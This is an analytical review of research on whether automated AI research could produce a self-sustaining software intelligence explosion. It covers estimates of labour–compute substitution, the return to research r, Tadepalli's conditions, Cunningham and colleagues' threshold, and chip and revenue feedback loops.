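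The ratio is doubtful. If OpenAI's final runs took only a tenth of its research and development compute, nine times as much went to everything else. Critics also pointed out that the method puts OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost around $30 million, a small fraction of the reported $1 billion. An error of the same proportion every year would change only the constant and not the estimate of σ, but an error that grew or shrank as laboratories changed how they worked would affect the estimate.

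Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different parts of the data and different methods:

| Variation | σ, counting operations | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences on pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

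The paper describes the results as similar throughout, but σ = 0.89 is below 1, so research input has a ceiling. In practice that ceiling would be distant, at more than 300 times the original input. A workforce 100 times as large would still multiply research input by about 7, compared with 10 at σ = 1.

Whitfill and Wu give some reason to prefer the version with near-frontier experiments. They point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. This is only weak evidence, because adding a variable can make an estimate worse when both models are wrong. They leave the choice open, and they also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

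The method is also limited in a way that better data would not fix, because it treats all labour as alike and relies only on evidence from what laboratories were able to buy. In 2020, a laboratory could hire more people but not people who think 30 times as fast.

### Five researchers on a 900-fold workforce

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee. Each copy has that employee's skills but thinks 30 times as fast, so the copies provide 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on additional chips of their own.

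The interviewers asked about a large project each researcher had worked on, and then how long the next few years or decades of progress would take. They also discussed specific ways to save compute. The estimates for these apply mostly to the experimental part of a project, while those for better priorities apply to the whole project.

| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | No bugs in experiments | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better priorities |
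|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs | About as much as from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | Very large | Very little |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 1.05 times | 1.1 to 1.15 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times | 1.05 times |

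Forethought summarises the overall range as 2 to 20 times. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of jobs was already waiting for chips.

With equal weights and no overlap between copies, 900 times the labour would give a 30-fold increase at σ = 1. A twofold gain corresponds to σ = 0.5 and a 20-fold gain to about 0.93. If waiting for experiments explains the whole shortfall, all five answers suggest complements, but some of the shortfall must come from overlap and from the way the interviewers set up the scenario. The stock of chips grows with calendar time, so a laboratory that makes ten years' progress in three has only three years' growth in computing power to work with.

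The range is 0.10 to 0.44 when expressed as a power of labour. The two guesses about Anthropic in the previous section, 0.19 and 0.43, lie within it. All these figures are guesses, and the interviewees had to extrapolate far beyond anything they had seen. Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

### Getting more from the same chips

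The disagreement is widest over how much waste there is to remove. One interviewee thought that competent researchers already choose their experiments nearly as well as anyone could, given how noisy the results are. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value. In the laboratory with 20,000 ideas and room for 100 experiments, suppose that the best 100 ideas hold half the total value. Picking perfectly would then capture 50% of the value, a hundred times the 0.5% that picking at random would capture on average with the same chips. The possible gain depends largely on whether anyone can recognise the best ideas before testing them. Copies could read the entire research literature first, which no person can do, but more reading won't help if only experiments can show which ideas are good.

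Copies could also run smaller experiments. According to the interviewees, writing the code accounts for most of the cost of a small experiment, so cheap labour would allow many more. Cheap labour would help large runs less, because researchers usually find the bugs at small scale first. But small tests would miss some good methods. One interviewee gave the example of training models on human ratings of their answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

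Measurements of past progress also support this. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms for initial training raised efficiency 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. A laboratory confined to small models would have missed much of the gain at the frontier. In an appendix, they consider an extreme case in which an algorithm is useful only once training compute is large enough for it. Copies could then keep inventing better algorithms, but the laboratory couldn't benefit from them until it had more chips.

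Some work needs few large experiments. One interviewee mentioned prompting, the design of software that lets a model use tools, and fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a little extra training. A shortage of talent holds back fine-tuning more than a shortage of compute does. Programs that make chips run a model faster also take little compute to test, since a short timing run shows whether they work. These gains can run out, though. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. After that, faster progress has to come from research whose tests need more compute.

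Another reply is that experiment compute may not stay fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that algorithmic improvements have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a given model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. In the formula, E then rises along with L, and a low σ slows progress less.

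The gain disappears if the laboratory uses the new method to train a larger or more capable model and scales up its experiments to match. It could avoid this by holding its best model at the same level for a while and using the saved computing power for more experiments. Training and inference also don't have to become more efficient together. Most experiments involve training, while running copies depends on inference, and a technique that reduces the computing power needed to run a model may not reduce the amount needed to train it.

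### Whether the ceiling is near today's staffing

The best-known numerical version of the objection comes from researchers at Epoch AI, whom Tom Davidson quotes in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They took a σ of 0.7, estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concluded that any acceleration from software alone would fade before software became ten times as efficient. With equal weights, that σ caps the pace of progress at about six times today's. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for the wider economy imply caps from 2 to 100 times today's pace.

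Davidson objects that these estimates come from modest changes in the mix of workers and machines, while AI research could see labour grow by a factor of thousands or millions. He expects σ to lie between about 0.83 and 1, where the cap is at least 30-fold and makes little difference early on. The claim about early growth is somewhat generous to his case, because after a thousandfold increase in labour, research input is 10 times its starting value at σ = 0.83 and 32 times at σ = 1. He gives only a 10–40% chance that software improvements worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute could occur within a year without more hardware.

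A low σ also implies that speed matters a great deal up to the level of present-day researchers and very little beyond it. At σ = 0.5, a staff ten times slower than today's would cut research input by a factor of 5.5, while a staff ten times faster would raise it by a factor of only 1.8. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of faster thought stopped just at the human level.

The number of researchers has an ordinary explanation. A sensible company spends on researchers or chips according to which adds more per dollar, so that researchers aren't left waiting for chips and chips don't sit unused. It ends up with a balance in which both are useful, but adding much more of one would help little without more of the other. High salaries and constant demand for more chips suggest that laboratories are roughly at that balance. This explanation works less well for speed and talent. Companies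 could not hire researchers who work ten times as fast as people, so their choices can't have set the ceiling at human speed.

Past growth in compute and labour is another reason to doubt a very low σ. By rough estimates, the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while research labour has grown at most 10,000-fold. If the two had to grow together, labour should long ago have become so scarce relative to compute that more chips were useless, but companies still compete to buy them.

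The number of near-frontier experiments has changed far less than raw compute, because the largest models grew as well. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so near-frontier experiments must have become scarcer, and that progress in algorithms should have slowed if they were essential. But a single laboratory may have kept up its number of experiments by spending more. A laboratory that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still run 500 tests, each at a thousandth of the model's cost, for another $50 million. Its research staff also grew over the same years, which could have hidden a shortage of experiments.

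### Varying labour while the chips stay fixed

Past data may not settle the question. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that existing data and assumptions are less reliable than most people think, and that new experiments are the best way forward. Whitfill and Wu planned to run randomised trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed among the data they would like from laboratories a trial in which teams would receive randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experiment compute. They suggest using AI labour instead of people to make the trial cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

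The third question would help separate waiting from overlap. If both inputs double, researchers wait no longer for chips than before, so if progress less than doubles, overlap is a likely cause.

However, doubling labour is too small a change to give a good estimate of σ. With equal weights and the same chips, it raises research input 1.33-fold if σ = 0.5 and 1.46-fold if σ = 2. That difference would be hard to detect among teams working on different problems. Ten times the labour raises research input 1.8-fold if σ = 0.5 and 4.3-fold if σ = 2. A laboratory could not hire ten times as many people for a trial and then dismiss them, but it could give some teams ten times as many copies for a month and hold their experiment compute constant.

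## When better software enlarges its own workforce fast enough to accelerate

A laboratory that cannot get more chips can still enlarge its AI workforce by improving its software. One number mainly determines whether the workforce can grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and published estimates of that number fall both above and below the level required.

### One turn of the loop

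Suppose a laboratory has AI researchers that can do everything its human researchers did. After some months, they find a way to run their model on half the computing power. The same chips can now run twice as many copies, which do up to twice as much research a month. But the laboratory has used up its easiest ideas, so halving the requirement again takes more work than the first halving did. Progress speeds up if it takes less than twice as much work, because the doubled workforce then finishes sooner than before, and slows down if it takes more than twice as much.

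Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with imaginary research papers in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A laboratory starts with one AI researcher, and each researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. If each takes three times as many, the first three doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after 8 months.

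Running a model of a given ability now takes much less computing power than it used to. OpenAI found that running an image-recognition system of a given accuracy took 18 times less computing power in 2017 than in 2012, and training one took 44 times less in 2019 than in 2012. Both kinds of efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 or 16 months. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite a doubling time of about 8 months for training efficiency and 3.6 months for the cost of running a model. Not all of the fall in running costs came from software, so they estimate about six months for both.

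People made nearly all of these gains, and a laboratory does not have to use them to run extra copies. GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a cheaper version of GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 was a larger and more capable model. Eth and Davidson observe that developers are usually more excited by products like GPT-4. A laboratory that always uses its gains to build a larger model may end up with better AI researchers without having more of them.

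### The condition on r

The law of idea production turns this story into a condition. Let A be the efficiency with which the laboratory runs its models. If copies do all the research and the number of chips is fixed, research input is proportional to efficiency, R = c · A, where c depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the law and dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

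The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The return to software research is r = λ/β, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. When research input grows steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. With λ = 1, the equation is the power-law version of Shulman's.

The time needed for each doubling is 2^(β−λ) times the time needed for the one before. Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling takes six months:

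| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in all | Twenty doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 28.5 months | 148 months | 983 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 38 months | 50 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and twenty make it about a million times. A small difference in r has little effect at first, but it determines whether a millionfold gain takes four years or a lifetime.

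If copies duplicate some of each other's work, a larger workforce makes less difference, so both the slowdown when r is below 1 and the acceleration when r is above 1 are weaker. With λ at 0.5 and r held fixed, ten doublings take 91 months at r = 0.8 and 47 months at r = 1.2.

### What full automation does and does not guarantee

All three rows of the table describe a laboratory without human researchers. Automating the last human task lets the workforce grow with software efficiency, but progress still slows if r is below 1.

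Even if progress slows down, it may start from a very high speed. Eth and Davidson guess that the sudden increase in research labour could cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. With a first doubling of one month, every figure in the table shrinks to a sixth, and even at r = 0.8 a thousandfold gain takes only about two years. In their example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in the first year. They very roughly liken this to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems from software and hardware together. If a government froze the supply of chips at that point, AI progress would therefore continue for at least a year, even without any acceleration.

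At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 55 months. This can't happen, because a copy always needs some computation to think. As software approaches the minimum computation a piece of research requires, further work brings smaller and smaller gains, and r falls to zero.

Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Eth and Davidson see no reason why it should lie just above the first fully automated researchers, because training such systems will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which should leave much room for improvement. This is a reason to think that better methods exist, but it doesn't show that researchers could find them quickly enough to keep r above 1.

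Training time could slow progress much earlier. At r = 1.2 the eleventh doubling would take less than two months, and training a leading model can take longer. Some improvements, such as faster programs for running a finished model, need no retraining. For the others, a laboratory could use part of each gain to shorten the next training run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the laboratory can train a model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective computation. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, although shortening the runs would mean gaining less ability from each new model.

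An acceleration could also end because AI speeds up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that ends this way a growth spurt. Suppose two steps in running a model each take half the computing power, and AI researchers cut what one of them needs by a factor of a hundred. The total falls by just under half, and after that nearly all further reductions must come from the other step. A laboratory might measure r above 1 one year and below 1 the next.

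In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden try to estimate how far an acceleration would go. They give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same time. They measure years of progress at the recent overall rate, which includes gains from both better software and more computing power.

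Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated the effect of a millionfold improvement in software. The laboratory might start with 30,000 copies as good as top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It would end with 30 million copies, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person and surpassing the top expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one. The number of copies would grow only a thousandfold, because the rest of the improvement would make each copy faster and more capable. The simple loop, in which all gains become extra copies, therefore leaves out much of what these forecasts describe.

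In the Effective Altruism Forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. A commenter on LessWrong worried that the model's formal presentation would make the estimates look like evidence. The worry is reasonable, because the equations work out what follows from a value of r, and the forecast is no more reliable than that value.

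### Estimates of r

Since nobody has run a fully automated laboratory, researchers estimate r from the work of human ones. In steady growth, r is the ratio of two rates that they can observe:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

Tadepalli collects the main published estimates and adds his own:

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency doubling times in several fields, compared with growth in research input | None given | 1 to 4 |
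| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and co-authors | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Ege Erdil and his co-authors published the chess estimate in 2024 with only a standard error, and Tadepalli constructed the range from that. Most central values are above 1, but only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1. Several of the studies use the same kinds of data on algorithms and staff, so they are less independent than the number of rows suggests.

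Eth and Davidson's range is based on a wider set of cases. Researchers at Epoch AI had estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4, and at 0.8 for chess. They also estimated it at 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of 4, though they advise treating that estimate with great caution.

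They then raise their estimate for gains that the studies miss. Fine-tuning and faster ways of running a model multiply the benefits of better training, which might double r, and new abilities might double it again, giving a range of 1 to 4. But all the historical studies cover periods in which researchers had more computing power every year. To allow for a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson cut the range to about 0.5 to 2. This is the relevant range for self-sustaining acceleration, and it is centred on the threshold. The adjustments are informed guesses, and each is large enough to determine whether r is above or below the threshold.

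### How the choice of data changes the answer

Tadepalli avoids some of these adjustments by looking mainly at the cost of running models, which determines how many copies fit on the chips. He combines four measures of efficiency, giving the first half of the weight and each of the others a sixth. Using each one alone with his estimate of staff growth would give very different values of r:

| Measure of efficiency | Improvement per year | r from this measure alone |
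|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper chips | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image-recognition systems to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| The part of language-model training gains that does not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

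The measure of running costs fits the question best, but it is based on only a few openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025. Its 90% interval is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year.

The last measure is low because it leaves out improvements that help mainly in large models. Researchers who retrained older designs could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale made up 2,700-fold of that gain, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6. If a laboratory with fixed chips could make only gains of the remaining kind, its progress would slow almost at once. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected more computing power every year. With a fixed supply, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university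 laboratories already do. Past data can't show how well that search would go.

The measure of research input matters just as much. Tadepalli uses the growth of staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year, which gives r = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07 in continuous rates. If experiment compute also counts as research input, that input grows faster and r falls to 0.8. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate would give an r of about 4.4.

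The right count depends on where a laboratory's ideas come from. If its progress relies heavily on published work by the whole field, the growth of its own staff overstates the growth in research behind that progress, and r is higher than an estimate based on staff alone. If most useful ideas come from inside the leading companies, their own staff is the better measure. Those companies publish less than they used to, so their staff is probably a better measure today than it was for the older data.

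### Why people may be a poor guide to copies

These estimates use data on people to predict what copies would do, so they assume that copies duplicate each other's work as much as people do. Suppose r is 1.2 for human researchers, with λ at 0.7 and β at about 0.58. If copies duplicate more work because they think alike, lowering λ to 0.5, r falls to 0.86 and progress slows down. If they coordinate well enough to raise λ to 0.9, r rises to about 1.5. The difficulty of finding new ideas, β, is the same in all three cases.

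Changes in a growing human staff also distort estimates of r. Dividing by headcount makes r look too low if recruits are less able than existing staff, and crediting people with the gains from their additional chips makes it look too high.

The additional chips may also have made ideas easier to find. Each time laboratories moved to larger models, researchers could try methods that nobody had tested at that size. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may have been finding the easy ideas at each new scale. With a fixed number of chips, researchers can't move to a new scale, so diminishing returns could set in sooner than we would expect from the historical record.

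Better data may explain part of past progress too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering out poor training text seems to give a one-time gain. Copies may be able to keep producing new practice problems with automatically checked answers for later training, but this would be a different process from the one behind the older gains.

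Finally, the formula for r requires steady growth, but AI research staff numbers rose much faster after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 than before. Tadepalli acknowledges that he compares staff growth since then with efficiency gains from other periods, one of which began in 2012.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The simple condition on r assumes that AI can already do every research task. Tadepalli considers the period when people still do some of them. In his model, better efficiency adds AI researchers, and better capability increases the share of tasks they can do. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit progress, while improving only capability spreads the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

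Each condition has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1:

efficiency return = v / n

capability return = k · s · h / ((1 − σ) · n)

Here v is the growth rate of efficiency, n is the growth rate of research staff, and h is the growth rate of the task length that models can handle. The part of h that comes from better software is s, and k describes how quickly the remaining human work shrinks as that task length grows. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

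The efficiency return is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling that acceleration requires. The capability return is 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22), so each doubling of research raises the ceiling on research capacity about 11-fold.

The capability estimate is less reliable than its distance from 1 suggests. It depends on how METR's long tasks vary in length, and only 15 of the 96 tasks take people more than four hours. Fitting Tadepalli's curve to all tasks longer than one hour lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52 and the return to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead lowers the return to about 1.3. Making both changes lowers it to about 0.5, which would make capability the stricter limit.

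To see how such uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The median capability return was 2.01, well below his main estimate, because the ranges for k and σ include many less favourable values.

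He warns that 49% is the share of draws from distributions he chose, not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. The data behind those distributions are noisy and come from past AI development. The figure also follows almost directly from his estimate of efficiency, because a return centred on 1.07 with a wide margin of error will exceed 1 in slightly more than half of draws, whatever makes the margin wide. His finding that efficiency was the lower return in 80% of draws is more robust, because it doesn't depend on whether either return exceeds 1.

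In Tadepalli's model, automation is never complete, but acceleration is still possible if the remaining human share shrinks quickly enough. In the simple model, even full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so its results are probably too favourable to acceleration.

### Cunningham and colleagues' threshold

Disagreements about "recursive self-improvement" often come from different uses of the term. In a research note published by METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham observe that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development without people. They and their co-authors define narrower terms. Research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same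 cost, even if people still have jobs. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI is enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. They call it an intelligence explosion only if capabilities would become infinite in finite time.

Their test follows a gain in software around the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if the product of the three effects is greater than 1:

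return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. In Epoch AI's data, doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 for the last effect. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as many points. They set the return to research, which corresponds to r, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to grow about threefold a year. The remaining effect must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional point must raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

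They compare this with the record of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, or about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. With these values, doubling algorithmic efficiency would increase research effort by a little over half a doubling, which is too little to sustain an acceleration.

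The verdict depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Keeping the growth of research inputs at threefold a year, other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite would move the threshold as follows:

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

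The 9% estimate would pass the test at a growth rate of tenfold a year. That rate is an Epoch AI estimate covering every stage of producing a model, while the threefold figure covers only initial training.

The 9% figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold gain is very likely too high, and if the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%. But the calculation spreads the gain evenly over 16 points, and they expect newer improvements to matter more. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

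A different calculation from the same paper gives a much lower figure for the AI researchers' own contribution. Older estimates imply that one point of capability is worth about 15 to 30% more copies. If laboratories spend their money sensibly, how much those copies add to research depends on their share of its cost. If running copies takes a tenth of the research budget, one more point raises research effort by 1.5 to 3%. Even at 30%, running copies would have to take about half the budget to reach the threshold. Laboratories don't publish this share, though it has probably grown quickly.

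The main calibration also leaves out the loop that matters most to the argument from copying, in which making models cheaper to run allows more copies. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could make progress accelerate even if more capable models alone do not, but they also cite evidence that it is currently weak. METR measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model, as spending on them rose. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one kind of optimisation, but it is a direct test of what more AI labour adds.

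Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several limits that could stop an acceleration, including data, computing power and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether acceleration would show in laboratory data

Reported gains from AI have risen, but they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Neither figure measures research progress, since a laboratory can merge much more code without learning much more about how to train models.

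Anthropic assessed research judgement more directly by comparing its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better than people half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This suggests that AI is taking on harder parts of the work, as Tadepalli's capability condition requires, but it gives little information about how fast new copies become cheaper.

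The 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff later reported looks large enough to pass Cunningham and colleagues' test. Their threshold is a 15% gain per point, which compounds over 16 points to a roughly ninefold gain, or nearly twelvefold if treated as a continuous rate, as in their equation. But the staff were describing a newer internal model. If it scores well over 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 12-fold gain could fall short.

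METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled is better evidence of a speed-up, but not necessarily of a self-sustaining one. Anthropic's staff and chips were growing during the same period. Handing many tasks to AI for the first time also speeds up a laboratory, but that speed-up fades if r is below 1.

The doubling is faster than a loop with r only slightly above 1 would produce. At r = 1.2 and λ = 1, software has to become 64 times as efficient before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, this takes more than two years. If METR's estimate is right, much of the speed-up probably came from AI taking over or assisting with more of the work, rather than from copies reducing the computing power needed to run further copies.

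This also makes the loop hard to detect early. A laboratory with r = 0.8 takes 13.1 months to double its efficiency twice, and one with r = 1.2 takes 11.3 months. METR's estimate for Anthropic is far too uncertain to reveal such a difference, even if staff and chips had stayed fixed.

Forecasters gave rapid acceleration a modest chance before most of these data existed. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert saw a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, put the chance at 8%. Effective compute includes additional chips as well as better software, so a tripling would not prove that software alone could sustain the acceleration.

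Better measurements of efficiency inside the laboratories would do the most to narrow the range of plausible answers. In Tadepalli's simulation, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for all his other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues also list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns. They ask companies to publish the computing power used to train their models after 2024, because without those figures outsiders can't tell how much of a new model's ability came from better software.

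## How fast the stock of computing power can grow

Laboratories install more chips every year, and AI can speed up this growth in two ways. AI researchers can help design better chips, so that each chip runs more copies of them, and AI products earn money that pays for more chips. Like the software loop, both of these loops lead to more copies, but they also depend on manufacturing and construction.

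### Two loops that pass through factories

Suppose AI researchers design a chip that runs twice as many copies as today's best chip for the same price. Engineers still have to test the design, a factory needs months to make each batch, and somebody has to install the chips in a building with enough power. The new design also doesn't improve the chips the laboratory already owns, whereas a program that halves the computing power each copy needs works on every compatible chip as soon as the laboratory installs it.

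A laboratory with 100,000 chips might add 150,000 during the year. A program that runs twice as many copies on each chip would double the laboratory's copies on the first day, and by the end of the year its 250,000 chips would do the work of 500,000. If instead each new chip did twice the work of an old one, nothing would change on the first day, and by the end of the year the laboratory would have the equivalent of 400,000 old chips. When the stock grows this fast, a new design spreads quickly once a factory produces it in volume, so most of the delay comes before volume production. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia recently began shipping its next generation of chips, called Rubin, but had recorded no sales of them by the end of July 2026.

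The speed of the revenue loop depends on how much each chip earns. If $1 billion worth of chips brings in $500 million a year after running costs, and the owner spends all of it on more chips, the stock grows by 50% a year. If the same chips bring in $200 million, it grows by 20%. Selling more AI work tends to lower its price, so the loop weakens unless better models keep attracting new customers. Borrowing can speed up the loop for a time, because investors pay for the chips before customers do.

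*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, suggests that AI improving its own algorithms could transform society within months, while other feedback loops may take five to 20 years. According to the article, though, an acceleration through the slower loops is more likely than most people realise.

### Why weak loops can accelerate together

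Suppose half of a laboratory's copies study software and half study chip design, and in each field every doubling of the research done so far makes the technology 1.5 times as good. If only software improves, each doubling of research gives the laboratory 1.5 times as many copies. The next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes 2/1.5, or about 1.33, times as long, and progress slows. Progress would slow in the same way if only chip design improved.

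If both improve, each chip does 1.5 times as much work and each copy needs only two thirds of the computing power. The laboratory can then run 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as many copies. That is more than the doubling it needs, so each round is shorter than the last. With a first round of 12 months, the times are:

| Doubling of research | Only software improves | Software and chips improve |
|---|---|---|
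| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16 months | 10.7 months |
| Third | 21.3 months | 9.5 months |
| Fourth | 28.4 months | 8.4 months |

A 1.5-fold gain per doubling of research is a return r of 0.58. Progress accelerates if the returns of the two fields add up to more than 1. Here they add up to 1.17, though neither field reaches 1 alone. The example ignores the time it takes to make and install chips, which would lengthen every round in the last column.

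*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a network of any number of technologies. Research in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive (faster than exponential) if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. The models of Cunningham and colleagues build on this work and also add up the strengths of the separate loops.

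AI doesn't have to take over all the research in a field for that field to contribute. In a simplified version with software, chips and revenue, the condition for acceleration is

r_software + a · r_chips + e > 1

Here a is the share of chip research that AI does. The last term, e, is the number of doublings in chip spending that each doubling in the number of copies causes. If customers pay nothing for the extra copies' work, e is zero.

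The data on Moore's law imply a return of about 5 for chips, far higher than most estimates for software. If software has a return of 0.8 and AI does only 5% of chip research, the sum is 0.8 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.05, slightly above the threshold even without extra revenue. But the formula sets σ between research tasks at 1, higher than in most growth models. The chip figure also measures transistor density, and designers may not be able to turn every gain in density into more copies.

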